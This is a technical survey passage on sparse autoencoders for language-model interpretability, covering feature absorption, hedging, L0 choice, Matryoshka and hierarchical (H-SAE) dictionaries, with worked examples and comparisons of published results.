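To explain why a parent would disappear and then return, Peng and colleagues use the idea of a molecule, a latent whose direction combines several atoms. Suppose there are atoms for "pet", "cat" and "dog", at right angles to each other. Every text about a cat has the vector $a_{\text{pet}} + a_{\text{cat}}$, every text about a dog has $a_{\text{pet}} + a_{\text{dog}}$, and the two are equally common. The best dictionary depends on how many latents it can devote to the family:

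| Latents | Directions, before scaling to length 1 | Does one latent fire on both animals? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2a_{\text{pet}} + a_{\text{cat}} + a_{\text{dog}}$ | Yes | 0.5 |
| 2 | $a_{\text{pet}} + a_{\text{cat}}$ and $a_{\text{pet}} + a_{\text{dog}}$ | No | 0 |
| 3 | $a_{\text{pet}}$, $a_{\text{cat}}$ and $a_{\text{dog}}$ | Yes, the "pet" latent | 0 |

A dictionary with one latent must use it for both animals, so the latent behaves like "pet". With two latents, each animal gets its own "molecule", which combines the general pet feature with the features specific to that animal, and the separate "pet" latent is lost. A dictionary with three latents has room for the separate "atoms", one for the general feature and one for what is specific to each animal.

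Two latents already reconstruct everything perfectly with only one active at a time, so adding a third for "pet" would improve neither reconstruction nor sparsity. But if strengths vary, one text may have "pet" at 0.9 and "cat" at 0.3 while another has the reverse, and no single direction can reproduce both. Texts about cats then fill part of a plane, as do texts about dogs, and each plane needs two latents. Sharing a "pet" latent reduces the total from four to three. The SAE therefore recovers the parent only if strengths vary and it is allowed to activate two latents for one animal.

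The "a" prefixes fit this account. In the 2,048-latent dictionary, the "ab" latent's direction was approximately 0.85 times the largest dictionary's "ab" direction plus 0.36 times its "a" direction, and the "ap" and "as" latents were similar mixtures. Latents that share an atom should point in similar directions, and the median cosine between pairs of "a"-prefix latents fell from 0.144 at 32,768 latents to 0.008 at 131,072. But this analysis treats the largest dictionary's latents as the atoms, so it can't show whether they would split again in a larger dictionary.

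### Too few or too many active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, trained SAEs at three values of L0 on data generated from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. At an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered all the features. At 18, it recovered many but mixed others together. At 5, every latent combined a main feature with positive amounts of the features that tended to occur with it and negative amounts of those that tended not to.

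Training favors these mixtures. At an L0 of 5, the mixed dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary with the correct directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it. Anyone comparing SAEs by reconstruction error at a low L0 would reject the correct one.

In one of their worked examples, the two features happen to be a parent and child. The first feature occurs alone on 40% of inputs, both features occur on another 40%, and only one latent may fire. With the correct directions, the average error is 0.4. If the first latent mixes the two features in a ratio of 60 to 40, the error falls to 0.154. This calculation keeps the second latent on the second feature. If the second latent instead points along the sum of the two features, and the first keeps its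 correct direction, the error is zero and the result is ordinary absorption.

For real models, they looked for the L0 below which latents rapidly become more similar to each other. With 32,768 latents, this was around 200 for both Gemma 2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and small groups of latents also predicted labelled concepts best at that L0. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100. They caution that the method is better at ruling out bad L0 values than at finding the best one.

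A low L0 may explain some of the evidence against Peng and colleagues' finding that parents return in larger dictionaries. Chanin and colleagues found the opposite, with more absorption in larger dictionaries, but the SAE they examined most closely had an L0 of 59. However, raising L0 in their experiments also made first-letter latents fire on the wrong words. Peng and colleagues used embeddings of whole texts and suggest testing the residual stream next. Until someone runs that test with a higher L0, we don't know whether parents return in the activations that most hierarchy methods use.

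The correct L0 also depends on dictionary size. A dictionary with room for only 25 of the 50 features did best near 7.6 active latents, not 11. The control that removed the dip for "a" shows the same trade-off. It allowed 128 active latents in a dictionary of 512, so a quarter of them fired on every text, and the share of Gemini latents that persisted in larger dictionaries fell from 59.2% to 43.2%. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also suspect that a single L0 can be too low for some latents and too high for others, in which case no one setting would suit both "animal" and "corgi".

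### Theories that predict a permanent loss

Other theoretical results differ on how much training can recover. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that features are identifiable even when their number is unknown, if few are active at once and they are nearly orthogonal. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats a general feature as a combination of specific ones. On that view, SAEs recover the specific features more easily because those features are sparser and overlap less, which partly explains absorption.

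Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They show that when data is so sparse that inputs rarely contain more than one feature, an SAE can reach zero error without recovering any true feature. Peng and colleagues avoid this by assuming that features occur in many combinations. Tang and colleagues also show that training can get stuck in poor solutions, including absorbing ones produced by hierarchies. The recovery principle doesn't address this because it assumes a dictionary whose error is already close to the best possible.

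The most direct conflict comes from *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026), which proves that the best possible dictionary under an L1 penalty never contains a latent that fires only when another one does, unless the two have the same direction. If a "labrador" latent fires only when a "dog" latent does, some small change to the code will always lower the loss. Splitting and absorption both remove the problem by making the latents fire on different inputs.

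Dorrell tested this on an SAE trained on GPT-2 small's residual stream. Among 3,700 frequently active latents, no pair broke the rule on the kind of text used for training. Some pairs broke it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, so not every set of latents would satisfy the rule. A larger dictionary doesn't help either, because activating one latent that points along the sum of two others incurs a smaller L1 penalty than activating both. With unlimited latents, the penalty therefore favors a separate latent for every distinct input.

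Both theories can be right because they describe different objectives. TopK limits the number of active latents but does not favor using fewer than the limit, while an L1 penalty increases with the activation of every latent. Peng and colleagues also require latents to be clearly distinct, which rules out a dictionary with a latent for every input.

Peng and colleagues disagree with Dorrell about the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, which Anthropic trained with an L1 penalty. The dictionaries have a cluster of similar latents for places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. Peng and colleagues think that the penalty was too high, and that a dictionary with enough active latents would separate the shared region from the individual places. Dorrell's result implies that lowering the penalty would not be enough, because if a place latent fires only when the region latent does, the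 pair is unstable at any L1 penalty above zero.

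## Ordered dictionaries and links found after training

An ordinary sparse autoencoder can lose the concept "dog" because its loss rewards codes that describe corgis without it. One remedy is to change the loss so that losing "dog" makes reconstruction worse. Bussmann and colleagues do this by putting the latents in a fixed order and requiring the first ones to reconstruct the input on their own. They call this a Matryoshka SAE, after the Russian nesting dolls.

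### The nested loss

A Matryoshka SAE has the same encoder and decoder as an ordinary SAE. The designer picks several sizes, $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, and training minimizes the sum of the reconstruction errors at all of them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \Big\lVert x - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i=1}^{m} h_i d_i \Big\rVert_2^2$$

For Gemma 2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues used sizes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536, the last being the whole dictionary. The first 2,048 latents affect the error at all five sizes, and the last 34,816 affect it only at the largest. A "dog" latent reduces the smallest dictionary's error on every text about dogs, while a "corgi" latent reduces it on only a few. Because the smallest dictionary has room for few latents, general ones tend to fill it.

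Absorption now has a price. In the earlier worked example, "dog" occurs alone on 20% of inputs and with "corgi" on another 10%, and the two directions are at right angles with strength 1. Suppose a Matryoshka SAE has two latents and two sizes, so the first latent must also work alone:

| Code | Error, first latent only | Error, both latents | Average active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |
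| Absorbing | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |

On corgi inputs, the faithful code's first latent reconstructs the "dog" part but not the "corgi" part, while the absorbing code's first latent is inactive and reconstructs neither. An ordinary SAE's loss doesn't count the error from using the first latent alone. By that loss, both codes reconstruct the input equally well, so training favors the absorbing code because it is sparser.

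This protection can fail if "dog" and "corgi" are both among the first 2,048 latents, because every error term then includes both, and "corgi" can absorb "dog" as before. Bussmann and colleagues also tried drawing new sizes at random for each batch, which separates any two latents some of the time. On Gemma, this did about as well as fixed sizes or slightly worse.

The order also depends on how much each latent improves reconstruction, so the more general latent does not always come first. Suppose "corgi" has strength 3 instead of 1. A first latent for "dog" alone would leave an error of 0.9, because it misses a squared length of 9 on 10% of inputs. A first latent that combines both directions and fires only on corgis would leave an error of 0.2. The specific latent would therefore come first, and the "dog" latent after it would not fire on corgis.

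### What Matryoshka SAEs recover

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data generated from a tree of 20 features, in which a child feature can occur only with its parent. They gave each SAE exactly 20 latents. Parent latents stopped firing when their children were active in the ordinary SAE, but kept firing in the Matryoshka SAE. Each Matryoshka latent's direction also closely matched one true feature, with slight mixing.

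The second test used a four-layer language model trained on simple children's stories, the same one in which a latent for female words stopped firing on "Lily" as the dictionary grew. A Matryoshka SAE with about 25,000 latents had a latent for female words without such exceptions, and separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue".

For Gemma 2-2B, they trained on 500 million tokens from layer 12 and compared the results with ordinary dictionaries of the same size. At an L0 of 40, the comparison with BatchTopK was as follows:

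| Measure | BatchTopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |

The tenfold reduction in absorption outweighs the loss of two percentage points. At higher L0 values, the language model also predicted text about as well from the Matryoshka reconstructions as from the ordinary ones. Matryoshka training took about 50% longer. The absorption scores again come from spelling, so the female-words example is still the best evidence about categories of meaning.

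Bussmann and colleagues also tested dictionaries on models that play only chess or Othello. These tests have the firmest ground truth, since the true features are facts about the board. The Matryoshka SAEs recovered these features about as well as the other designs at low L0 and somewhat worse at high L0, so nesting gave no advantage. The researchers suspect that the high L0 values were too large for such small models.

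Most of the activity is in the early latents. In another Gemma dictionary, with 36,864 latents and an L0 of 32, on average 22 of the active latents came from the first 2,304 and about three from the last 18,432, which make up half the dictionary. Each specific latent is therefore rarely active, so working out which general latents it belongs under takes a lot of text.

### Hedging in the inner levels

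In the worked example, the best single latent mixes "dog" and "corgi", although the nested loss relies on the assumption that a small dictionary will learn "dog" alone. This latent is tilted 22.5 degrees from "dog" towards "corgi", giving it a cosine of 0.92 with "dog" and 0.38 with "corgi". Its error is 0.059, compared with 0.1 for a latent pointing exactly along "dog", because it covers part of the "corgi" direction on corgi inputs and loses only a little when "dog" occurs alone.

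In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call this blending "hedging" and confirm it in trained SAEs. They trained a one-latent SAE on two features, a parent and a child that was present in 20% of the parent's cases. The child's share of the latent was about a quarter of the parent's, in both the encoder and the decoder. A stronger sparsity penalty did not help, because the child never occurs without the parent, so adding it to the latent does not make the latent fire more often.

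Unlike absorption, which comes from the pressure for sparsity and gets worse in larger dictionaries, hedging comes from reconstruction error and gets worse in smaller ones. Hedging requires only that two features be correlated, so a general latent can pick up part of a feature that tends to appear with the latent's own feature. If the two features tend not to appear together, the latent picks up a negative amount of the second.

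To measure hedging in language models, they added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. They then calculated how far the old latents had moved along the directions of the new ones, and subtracted the movement along random directions. If the old latents had been free of hedging, adding new ones should not have changed them. Hedging appeared in dictionaries of every size tested, from 128 to 65,536 latents, and was much worse at 4,096 and below. The smallest level of the Gemma Matryoshka SAE, with 2,048 latents, is in that worse range.

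Their remedy is to give each level's error its own weight. In a parent's encoder, hedging adds a positive amount of the child and absorption adds a negative amount, so the right weight can make them cancel. They tried this with one parent and three children, each present in 15% of the parent's cases. With a weight of 0.25 on the inner level, the SAE was nearly perfect. With no weight on it, the parent latent showed absorption, and with too much, hedging. (They started training from the correct answer, so this shows that the weighting keeps a good dictionary in place, not that training will find one.)

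No single weight suits every child, though. When the children occurred in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's cases, the best compromise was about 0.17, but the parent latent still contained a little of the most common child and had a slight hole for the rarest.

On Gemma 2-2B, they used five levels, from 128 to 32,768 latents, and multiplied the weight by a constant factor at each step from the largest level to the smallest. With a factor of about 0.75, which gives the smallest level about a third of the weight of the largest, their SAE beat both the ordinary and the standard Matryoshka SAE on sparse probing, on splitting, and on a test of whether removing one concept leaves the others intact. They could not explain why scores on a related test of removing unwanted concepts improved at higher factors instead.

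Another problem is that the general latents can change when the dictionary is retrained. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for a stable set in Gemma 2-2B. After each training run, they scored the latents in the smallest reconstruction by their estimated effect on the model's next-token predictions. They kept the smallest set of latents that accounted for 90% of the total score, froze those latents' encoder directions and trained everything else from scratch. After seven rounds, 197 of the dictionary's about 65,000 latents had been selected in both of the last two rounds. Freezing the directions makes latents more likely to be selected again, so this is weaker evidence of stability than finding the same latents in independent runs. Latents can also score highly without being general, because the scores measure importance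 to prediction.

### Nesting without a fixed order

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, use the name Matryoshka SAE for a different method. They nest the number of active latents, which can come from anywhere in the dictionary, instead of the dictionary size. They reconstruct each input from its two strongest latents, then its four strongest, then eight and so on, and add up the errors.

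They describe the first few latents as coarse concepts and the later ones as finer detail. But the latents are ordered by how strongly they activate, so the order changes with the input. If "corgi" is the strongest latent on a picture of a corgi, it comes before "dog". The ordering therefore doesn't produce a fixed group of general latents, and nothing in the loss stops "corgi" from absorbing "dog".

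Their best results also came from codes that were hardly sparse. One version left only 0.7% of the variance in CLIP's image vectors unexplained, but about 17% of its latents were active on an average image. The dictionary had eight times as many latents as the vectors had dimensions, so the active latents outnumbered the dimensions. Such a code may be useful for editing or searching images, but it is hard to read as a short list of concepts.

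In *Unlocking Hierarchical Concept Discovery in Language Models Through Geometric Regularization*, Li and Ren change the sparsity penalty instead. They divide the latents into five groups and halve the penalty from each group to the next. They report less absorption with little loss in reconstruction, and say that negative correlations between the groups confirm a hierarchy. This is odd evidence, because a parent latent that fires whenever its child does should be positively correlated with it.

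### Matching pursuit

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replace the encoder. An ordinary encoder computes every latent's score from the original activation vector at once. Theirs uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing that chooses latents one at a time:

1. Start with the activation vector, minus the learned offset. This is the first residual.
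2. Take the dot product of the residual with every latent's direction, and choose the latent with the largest.
3. Use that dot product as the latent's strength, and subtract the latent's contribution from the residual.
4. Repeat with the new residual until it is small enough or the allowed number of steps runs out.

Suppose an input is the sum of two perpendicular directions, "dog" at strength 1.5 and "corgi" at strength 1.2, and the dictionary has a latent for each. The first step selects "dog" and subtracts it, leaving only the "corgi" part, which the second step removes exactly.

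If the second latent instead pointed along the sum of "dog" and "corgi", as in absorption, the first step would choose it at a strength of 1.91. This would remove equal amounts of both features, leaving 0.15 of "dog" and −0.15 of "corgi". The next step could remove the remaining "dog", but no latent could remove the negative "corgi". Matching pursuit therefore allows absorption, but absorption leaves some reconstruction error when the strengths of parent and child vary separately. If the two strengths were always equal, the absorbing latent would reconstruct every corgi perfectly in one step.

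Costa and colleagues compared several SAEs on the artificial tree from the Matryoshka experiments. In some versions, they made siblings' directions similar while keeping directions from different levels at right angles. With no similarity between siblings, the ordinary SAEs showed absorption. The Matryoshka SAE sometimes avoided it but pushed siblings' directions apart, and it failed in two of the four runs they display. Matching pursuit recovered every feature and strength exactly. It still did so when siblings had a cosine similarity of 0.3, but it recovered only part of the structure at 0.6 and did worse at 0.9.

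The setup of the comparison favors matching pursuit in two ways. Costa and colleagues trained for 15,000 steps, whereas Bussmann and colleagues used 40,000, so some of the Matryoshka failures may come from stopping early. Costa and colleagues also held the other SAEs to a target L0 of 1.36, the true average, while matching pursuit could continue until the residual was almost zero. Without a reward for using fewer latents, training does little to encourage absorption.

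The evidence from real models is mostly about images, and Costa and colleagues call their language results preliminary. In a small model trained on children's stories, the matching pursuit dictionary contained many similar directions, but the latents active together on a given input overlapped less than in ordinary SAEs. They had predicted this pattern for hierarchical features. However, each subtraction leaves a residual at right angles to the latent just chosen, so the procedure itself discourages similar latents from firing together. Low overlap would therefore be likely even if the model had no hierarchy. (Grandien and colleagues have since compared hierarchies from different SAE designs on images.)

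If "corgi" is stronger than "dog" on some input, matching pursuit chooses "corgi" first, so the order in which it chooses latents isn't a hierarchy either.

### From an order to links

None of these methods links latents to their parents, so researchers have to find the links after training. A Matryoshka SAE gives each latent a position, but a latent in the last group of the Gemma dictionary still has 30,720 earlier latents as possible parents.

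Bussmann and colleagues link latents using masked cosine similarity, a measure they adapted from Bricken and colleagues. It is the cosine similarity between two latents' activations across tokens, counting only the tokens on which a chosen one of the two is active. Bricken and colleagues computed it once with each latent as the chosen one and took the larger value, which doesn't distinguish parent from child. Bussmann and colleagues use only the tokens on which the child is active. They multiply the similarity by the ratio of the child's highest activation to the parent's, and accept a link if the result exceeds 0.6.

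Here is the calculation for a possible link from "female words" to "Lily", with made-up strengths. The "Lily" latent fires on five tokens:

| Token | "Lily" latent | "Female words" latent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 |

The products of the two columns add up to 53. The columns have lengths of 8.37 and 6.56, so the cosine is 53 ÷ (8.37 × 6.56) ≈ 0.97. If the "female words" latent reaches a maximum of 6 on other tokens, the final score is 0.97 × 5/6 ≈ 0.81, and the link passes. Activation coverage, which ignores strengths, is 80%.

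The reverse link fails. Suppose the squared strengths of "female words" add up to 1,600 over all its tokens, most of which are words like "she" and "her". The cosine over the full set is then only about 0.16, so "female words" is the parent.

Like coverage, this score would be zero if the "Lily" latent had absorbed its share of the general latent, so that the general latent no longer fired on "Lily". Bussmann and colleagues avoided this in ordinary SAEs by linking latents across six dictionaries of 30 to 10,000 latents each. The female-words latent in the 300-latent dictionary still fires on "Lily", so it can be linked to the "Lily" latent in the 1,000-latent dictionary. If a Matryoshka SAE keeps its general latents intact, researchers can look for both the general and the specific latent in one dictionary.

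A high score can still be misleading, as with coverage. For example, a latent that fires at a constant strength of 3 on every token in the data has a cosine of 0.96 with "Lily" on the five tokens, almost the same as "female words" has. The adjustment for maximum strength raises the constant latent's score to 1.6, because it lowers the score when the child is weak and raises it when the parent is weak. A procedure that used this score alone would choose the constant latent as the parent.

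Some latents also had more than one parent above the threshold. Bussmann and colleagues kept only the best parent for each, to make the trees easier to draw. They present the trees as a way to find groups of latents worth inspecting, not as a full account of the model's structure.

### Feature families

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for links within a single ordinary dictionary. They trained TopK SAEs on embeddings of about 425,000 astrophysics and machine learning abstracts, with one vector per abstract. The three dictionaries they mainly studied had between 3,072 and 9,216 latents, with 16 to 64 active at a time.

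They define a feature family as a parent latent that fires often, together with several children that fire less often and share its broader concept. To find families, they count how often each pair of latents fires on the same abstract and normalize the counts. They then drop weak pairs and keep a maximum spanning tree, the set of links with the highest total score that connects the latents without a loop. In the family they show, every link has a normalized score above 0.1.

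A spanning tree of ten connected latents has nine links whatever the data look like. The tree shape therefore comes from the procedure, and only the choice of links is evidence about the latents. A link in a family may also be merely topical, like the link from jazz to John Coltrane.

Ye, O'Neill and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Dense Text Embeddings Reveal Hierarchical Feature Sub-Structure*, report that when they arrange the latents by family, the table of which latents fire together is close to block diagonal, meaning that most joint firing happens within families. This is good evidence that the clusters are real, but two clusters on unrelated topics would give the same pattern even if neither had a parent latent.

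### Links from directions

Links can also come from the directions of the latents. The idea of breaking language vectors into a sparse set of shared directions is older than today's language models. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016) describes a dictionary of about 2,000 directions, called atoms, learned from 300-dimensional word vectors. Each word uses at most five atoms. The atoms for "tie" include one near "trousers" and "blouse", one near "goalless" and "equaliser", and one near "wires" and "cables". Each atom groups many words under a broader topic, so the atoms and words form a loose two-level hierarchy, although the method was designed to separate the senses of a word.

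Bussmann and colleagues applied the same method to a dictionary's own directions. Their meta-SAE takes each latent's direction as input and rebuilds it from, on average, four directions in a dictionary a quarter of the size. If the latents for several dog breeds all contain a "dog" component, the meta-SAE can learn "dog" and link it to each of them.

For Bussmann and colleagues' largest dictionaries, the meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions of an ordinary SAE and 42% for a Matryoshka SAE. They treat the lower number as an improvement because it means the latents share less. But it also leaves the meta-SAE less shared structure from which to find links. When a "dog" latent fires alongside a "corgi" latent, the "corgi" latent no longer needs to contain the "dog" direction, so the link has to be found from the two latents firing together.

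Hedging can also leave evidence of links between features. In a case study for *Feature Hedging*, the researchers added one latent to a Gemma dictionary of 8,192 and continued training. The new latent fired on links to CSS files, which control how web pages look. The old latent that lost the most of this new direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used mostly for linking CSS files. The researchers read the two as a probable parent and child, since "rel" can link to other kinds of file too. But features that are merely correlated can leave the same evidence, and a CSS file is not a kind of "rel" attribute.

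## A two-level autoencoder with gated sub-dictionaries

With a Matryoshka SAE, researchers still have to work out after training which latents belong together. The H-SAE of Muchane and colleagues groups them from the start by giving every general latent its own small dictionary of specific ones. The latents in these small dictionaries, called sub-latents, can fire only if their parent does.

### Tree-structured sparse coding

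This rule is older than sparse autoencoders. Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010), in *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, arranged the entries of a dictionary in a tree and looked for codes in which an entry has a nonzero strength only if all its ancestors do. They replaced the L1 penalty with

$$\Omega(h) = \sum_j w_j \,\lVert h_{T(j)} \rVert$$

Here $h_{T(j)}$ is the vector of strengths for entry $j$ and everything beneath it, $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ can be the Euclidean norm, and $w_j$ is a positive weight. A child's strength counts in its own term and in the term of every ancestor. Each term is smallest when entry $j$ and everything beneath it are zero, so the penalty tends to switch off whole branches.

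This changes the arithmetic of absorption. In the earlier worked example, an input with both "dog" and "corgi" activates two latents at strength 1 in the faithful code, and one at strength $\sqrt{2}$ in the absorbing code. With all weights equal to 1, the penalties are:

| Code | L1 penalty | Tree penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful, "corgi" beneath "dog" | 2 | 2.41 |
| Absorbing, "corgi" beneath "dog" | 1.41 | 2.83 |
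| Absorbing, "corgi" at the top of its own tree | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The tree penalty is higher for absorption than for the faithful code only if the specific latent is beneath the general one. A "corgi" latent at the top of its own tree can still absorb "dog" with no more penalty than before. The same problem can occur in the H-SAE.

Jenatton and colleagues fixed the shape of the tree in advance, with at most five levels, and learned a dictionary to fit it. They report that this improved the reconstruction of small patches of natural images and produced hierarchies of topics from text documents. They also point out that the learned entries will have to "self-organize" to match whatever tree the designer imposes, so a tree produced by such a method is no evidence that the data contain one.

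The penalty doesn't strictly guarantee the rule, either. Jenatton and colleagues note that if strengths can't be negative, a parent can be zero while its child is active. The H-SAE avoids this by enforcing the rule in the architecture. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes tree-structured sparse coding as the classical precedent for parent-child structure in artificial test data, and places the H-SAE among a growing number of designs with built-in hierarchy.

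### From activation vector to reconstruction

The H-SAE processes an activation vector $x$ in four steps:

1. An ordinary encoder scores every parent latent, and TopK keeps the 32 highest.
2. For each of these parents, a matrix projects $x$ onto a small subspace of 4 or 8 dimensions.
3. Within that subspace, a miniature SAE scores the parent's 16 or 64 sub-latents and keeps only the highest.
4. A second matrix carries the chosen sub-latent's direction back to the full space, and the decoder adds everything up.

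The reconstruction is therefore

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in A} \big( h_j d_j + g_j\, Q_j u_j \big)$$

where $A$ is the set of active parents, $h_j$ and $d_j$ are the parent's strength and direction, $g_j$ and $u_j$ are those of its chosen sub-latent, and $Q_j$ is the matrix that leads back to the full space. Each bracket has the form of a parent plus a refinement, as in Park and colleagues' geometry. There is no learned offset, because Muchane and colleagues found that including one made training less stable.

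Suppose the token is "corgi" in a sentence about the late queen, and its activation vector is the sum of five orthogonal directions: 2.0 of "dog", 0.8 of "British royal family", 1.2 of "corgi", 0.1 of "poodle" and 0.3 of "queen". These numbers are made up, and this small H-SAE keeps two parents instead of 32.

| Parent | Parent's strength | Scores of its sub-latents | Sub-latent kept |
|---|---|---|---|
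| Dog | 2.0 | Corgi 1.2, poodle 0.1 | Corgi |
| British royal family | 0.8 | Queen 0.3, prince 0 | Queen |
| Cars | 0 | Never computed | None |

The reconstruction omits only the 0.1 of "poodle", so the squared error is 0.01. But if the sentence compared corgis with poodles and both had strength 1.2, the H-SAE would still have to drop one, and the squared error would rise to 1.44.

The "corgi" sub-latent also belongs only to "dog". If "dog" is not among the 32 strongest parents in some text about the royal household, the sub-latent can't fire, even if the text is clearly about corgis. To represent corgis in that text, the H-SAE would need a second copy of "corgi" under "British royal family".

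### The loss

Training minimizes a weighted sum of four terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + 0.1\,\lVert x - \hat{x}_{\text{parents}} \rVert^2 + 0.001\,\mathcal{L}_1 + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}}$$

The first is the usual reconstruction error. The second is the error when the parents reconstruct the input without their sub-latents, much like the inner level of a Matryoshka SAE. In the example, the parents alone miss "corgi", "poodle" and "queen", which gives an error of 1.54 and adds 0.154 to the loss.

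This second term helps to keep the parents meaningful. A sub-latent never fires without its parent, so if part of the "dog" direction moved out of the parent and into every one of its sub-latents, the full reconstruction could be nearly as good as before, but the parents-only error would rise. The drawback is that, as with hedging in Matryoshka SAEs, a parent has a lower parents-only error if it includes some of its most common sub-latent's direction.

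The third term is an L1 penalty on strengths. TopK always selects 32 parents, even when the input has fewer than 32 things worth describing, and Muchane and colleagues found that very weak activations were often meaningless. The penalty pushes these activations towards zero. In the example, it adds at most about 0.004.

The last term favors directions at right angles to one another. In practice, it helped mainly by reducing the number of latents that never fire. The flat SAEs needed a separate auxiliary loss for this.

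### What the second level costs

The activation vectors of Gemma 2-2B have 2,304 entries. For an H-SAE with 16,384 parents, each with 16 sub-latents and a 4-dimensional subspace, scoring the parents takes about 38 million multiplications per token. Projecting onto the subspaces of the 32 active parents takes another 0.3 million, and scoring their sub-latents takes about 2,000. The H-SAE has 17 times as many latents as its top level alone but needs hardly any more computation, because it does not score the sub-latents of the other 16,352 parents.

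The following table compares the H-SAE with two flat SAEs, one with as many latents as the H-SAE has parents and one with as many latents as the H-SAE has in total. The weights are counted assuming each parent has its own matrices for projecting down and back up.

| | Flat SAE, small | H-SAE | Flat SAE, large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents | 16,384 | 278,528 | 278,528 |
| Weights | 75 million | 380 million | 1.28 billion |
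| Multiplications to encode a token | 38 million | 38 million | 642 million |

Muchane and colleagues did not analyze compute in detail, but they report that the H-SAE trained slightly faster than the flat baseline, whose auxiliary loss used a lot of memory.

### Reconstruction

The main experiments used layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B. About half of the billion tokens came from English Wikipedia and the rest from the 128 largest Wikipedias in other languages. Muchane and colleagues took the first 256 tokens of each English article, scaled every activation vector to length 1, and went through the data four times. The baseline, a flat TopK SAE trained on the same vectors, reconstructed them about as well as the Gemma Scope SAEs did.

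Across a range of dictionary sizes, the H-SAE reconstructed the activations better than the baseline, and its reconstructions degraded the language model's predictions less when they replaced the originals. An H-SAE with 64 sub-latents per parent did about as well as a flat SAE that used four times as much compute.

Whether that comparison is fair depends on what is held fixed. The H-SAE clearly performs better for a given amount of compute. But compute is nearly proportional to the number of top-level latents, so the flat SAE presumably had about four times as many of them as the H-SAE. The H-SAE would then have had about 16 times as many latents in total and more than twice as many weights. It could also use up to 64 active latents per token (32 parents and 32 sub-latents), while the flat SAE used 32. More active latents would be expected to improve reconstruction with or without a hierarchy.

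The hierarchy itself also may not improve reconstruction. Any sum of 32 parents and 32 sub-latents is a sum of 64 directions, and a flat dictionary of the same total size could contain all of them. The flat SAE could use any 64 of its directions together, while the H-SAE can only use combinations its tree allows. So with the same number of latents and the same L0, the best flat dictionary should reconstruct at least as well as the best H-SAE, unless the H-SAE's encoder is better at choosing which latents to activate.

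Grandien and colleagues ran nearly this comparison on image vectors, with 6,137 latents for the H-SAE, 6,144 for a flat TopK SAE and 64 active latents for both. The table shows the share of variance left unexplained, so lower is better:

| Source of the image vectors | Flat TopK SAE | H-SAE |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 11.0% | 11.5% |
| DINOv2, trained on images alone | 20.3% | 26.5% |
| Gemma 4 E2B, a language model that accepts images | 19.2% | 21.7% |

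The H-SAE was slightly worse on CLIP and clearly worse on DINOv2. (The evidence on Gemma 4 is mixed, because the H-SAE's reconstructions had higher cosine similarity with the originals, 0.95 against 0.90.) The advantage that Muchane and colleagues measured therefore probably comes from having more latents, and more of them active, for little extra compute. That advantage is still useful, since nobody can train a flat dictionary of unlimited size, but it is weak evidence that language model activations are organized hierarchically.

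This was a hard test for the H-SAE, though. To match the flat SAE's size, Grandien and colleagues gave it only 361 parents, with 32 active at a time. The average parent was active on about 9% of inputs, compared with 0.2% in an H-SAE with 16,384 parents. A latent that fires on that many images has to be extremely general, and its 16 sub-latents can't cover many of the more specific concepts under it. The small number of parents may partly explain why they found that the resulting hierarchy lacked semantic meaning.

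### Absorption and languages

Muchane and colleagues also ran the first-letter test from SAEBench. The H-SAE showed less absorption than the flat SAE, and its absorption grew more slowly with dictionary size.

Gating explains only part of this. It prevents a sub-latent from turning off its parent, so a "short" sub-latent beneath "starts with S" can't produce the error that Chanin and colleagues found. But the H-SAE can still learn "short" as a separate parent with the "starts with S" direction mixed in. Each parent has at most 64 sub-latents, and thousands of words begin with S, so many of those words can't have their own sub-latent beneath "starts with S".

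The number of active latents (L0) may explain another part of the H-SAE's lower absorption. In ordinary SAEs, absorption falls as L0 rises, and the H-SAE's sub-latents can double its L0. A flat SAE with 64 active latents would be the natural control for both absorption and reconstruction.

The remaining test measures redundancy. Flat SAEs sometimes learn separate latents for a French period and an English period, even though the language model shares many features between languages. Muchane and colleagues took 1,000 English passages of 16 to 48 tokens and translated them into French, Spanish and German with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. For each version, they recorded the eight strongest latents on the last token. They then compared the lists for two versions at a time and counted the latents that appeared in only one, which gives 0 for identical lists and 16 for lists with nothing in common.

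| Language pair | H-SAE: difference | Flat SAE: difference | H-SAE: shared latents | Flat SAE: shared latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–French | 8.4 | 9.8 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| English–Spanish | 8.2 | 9.6 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
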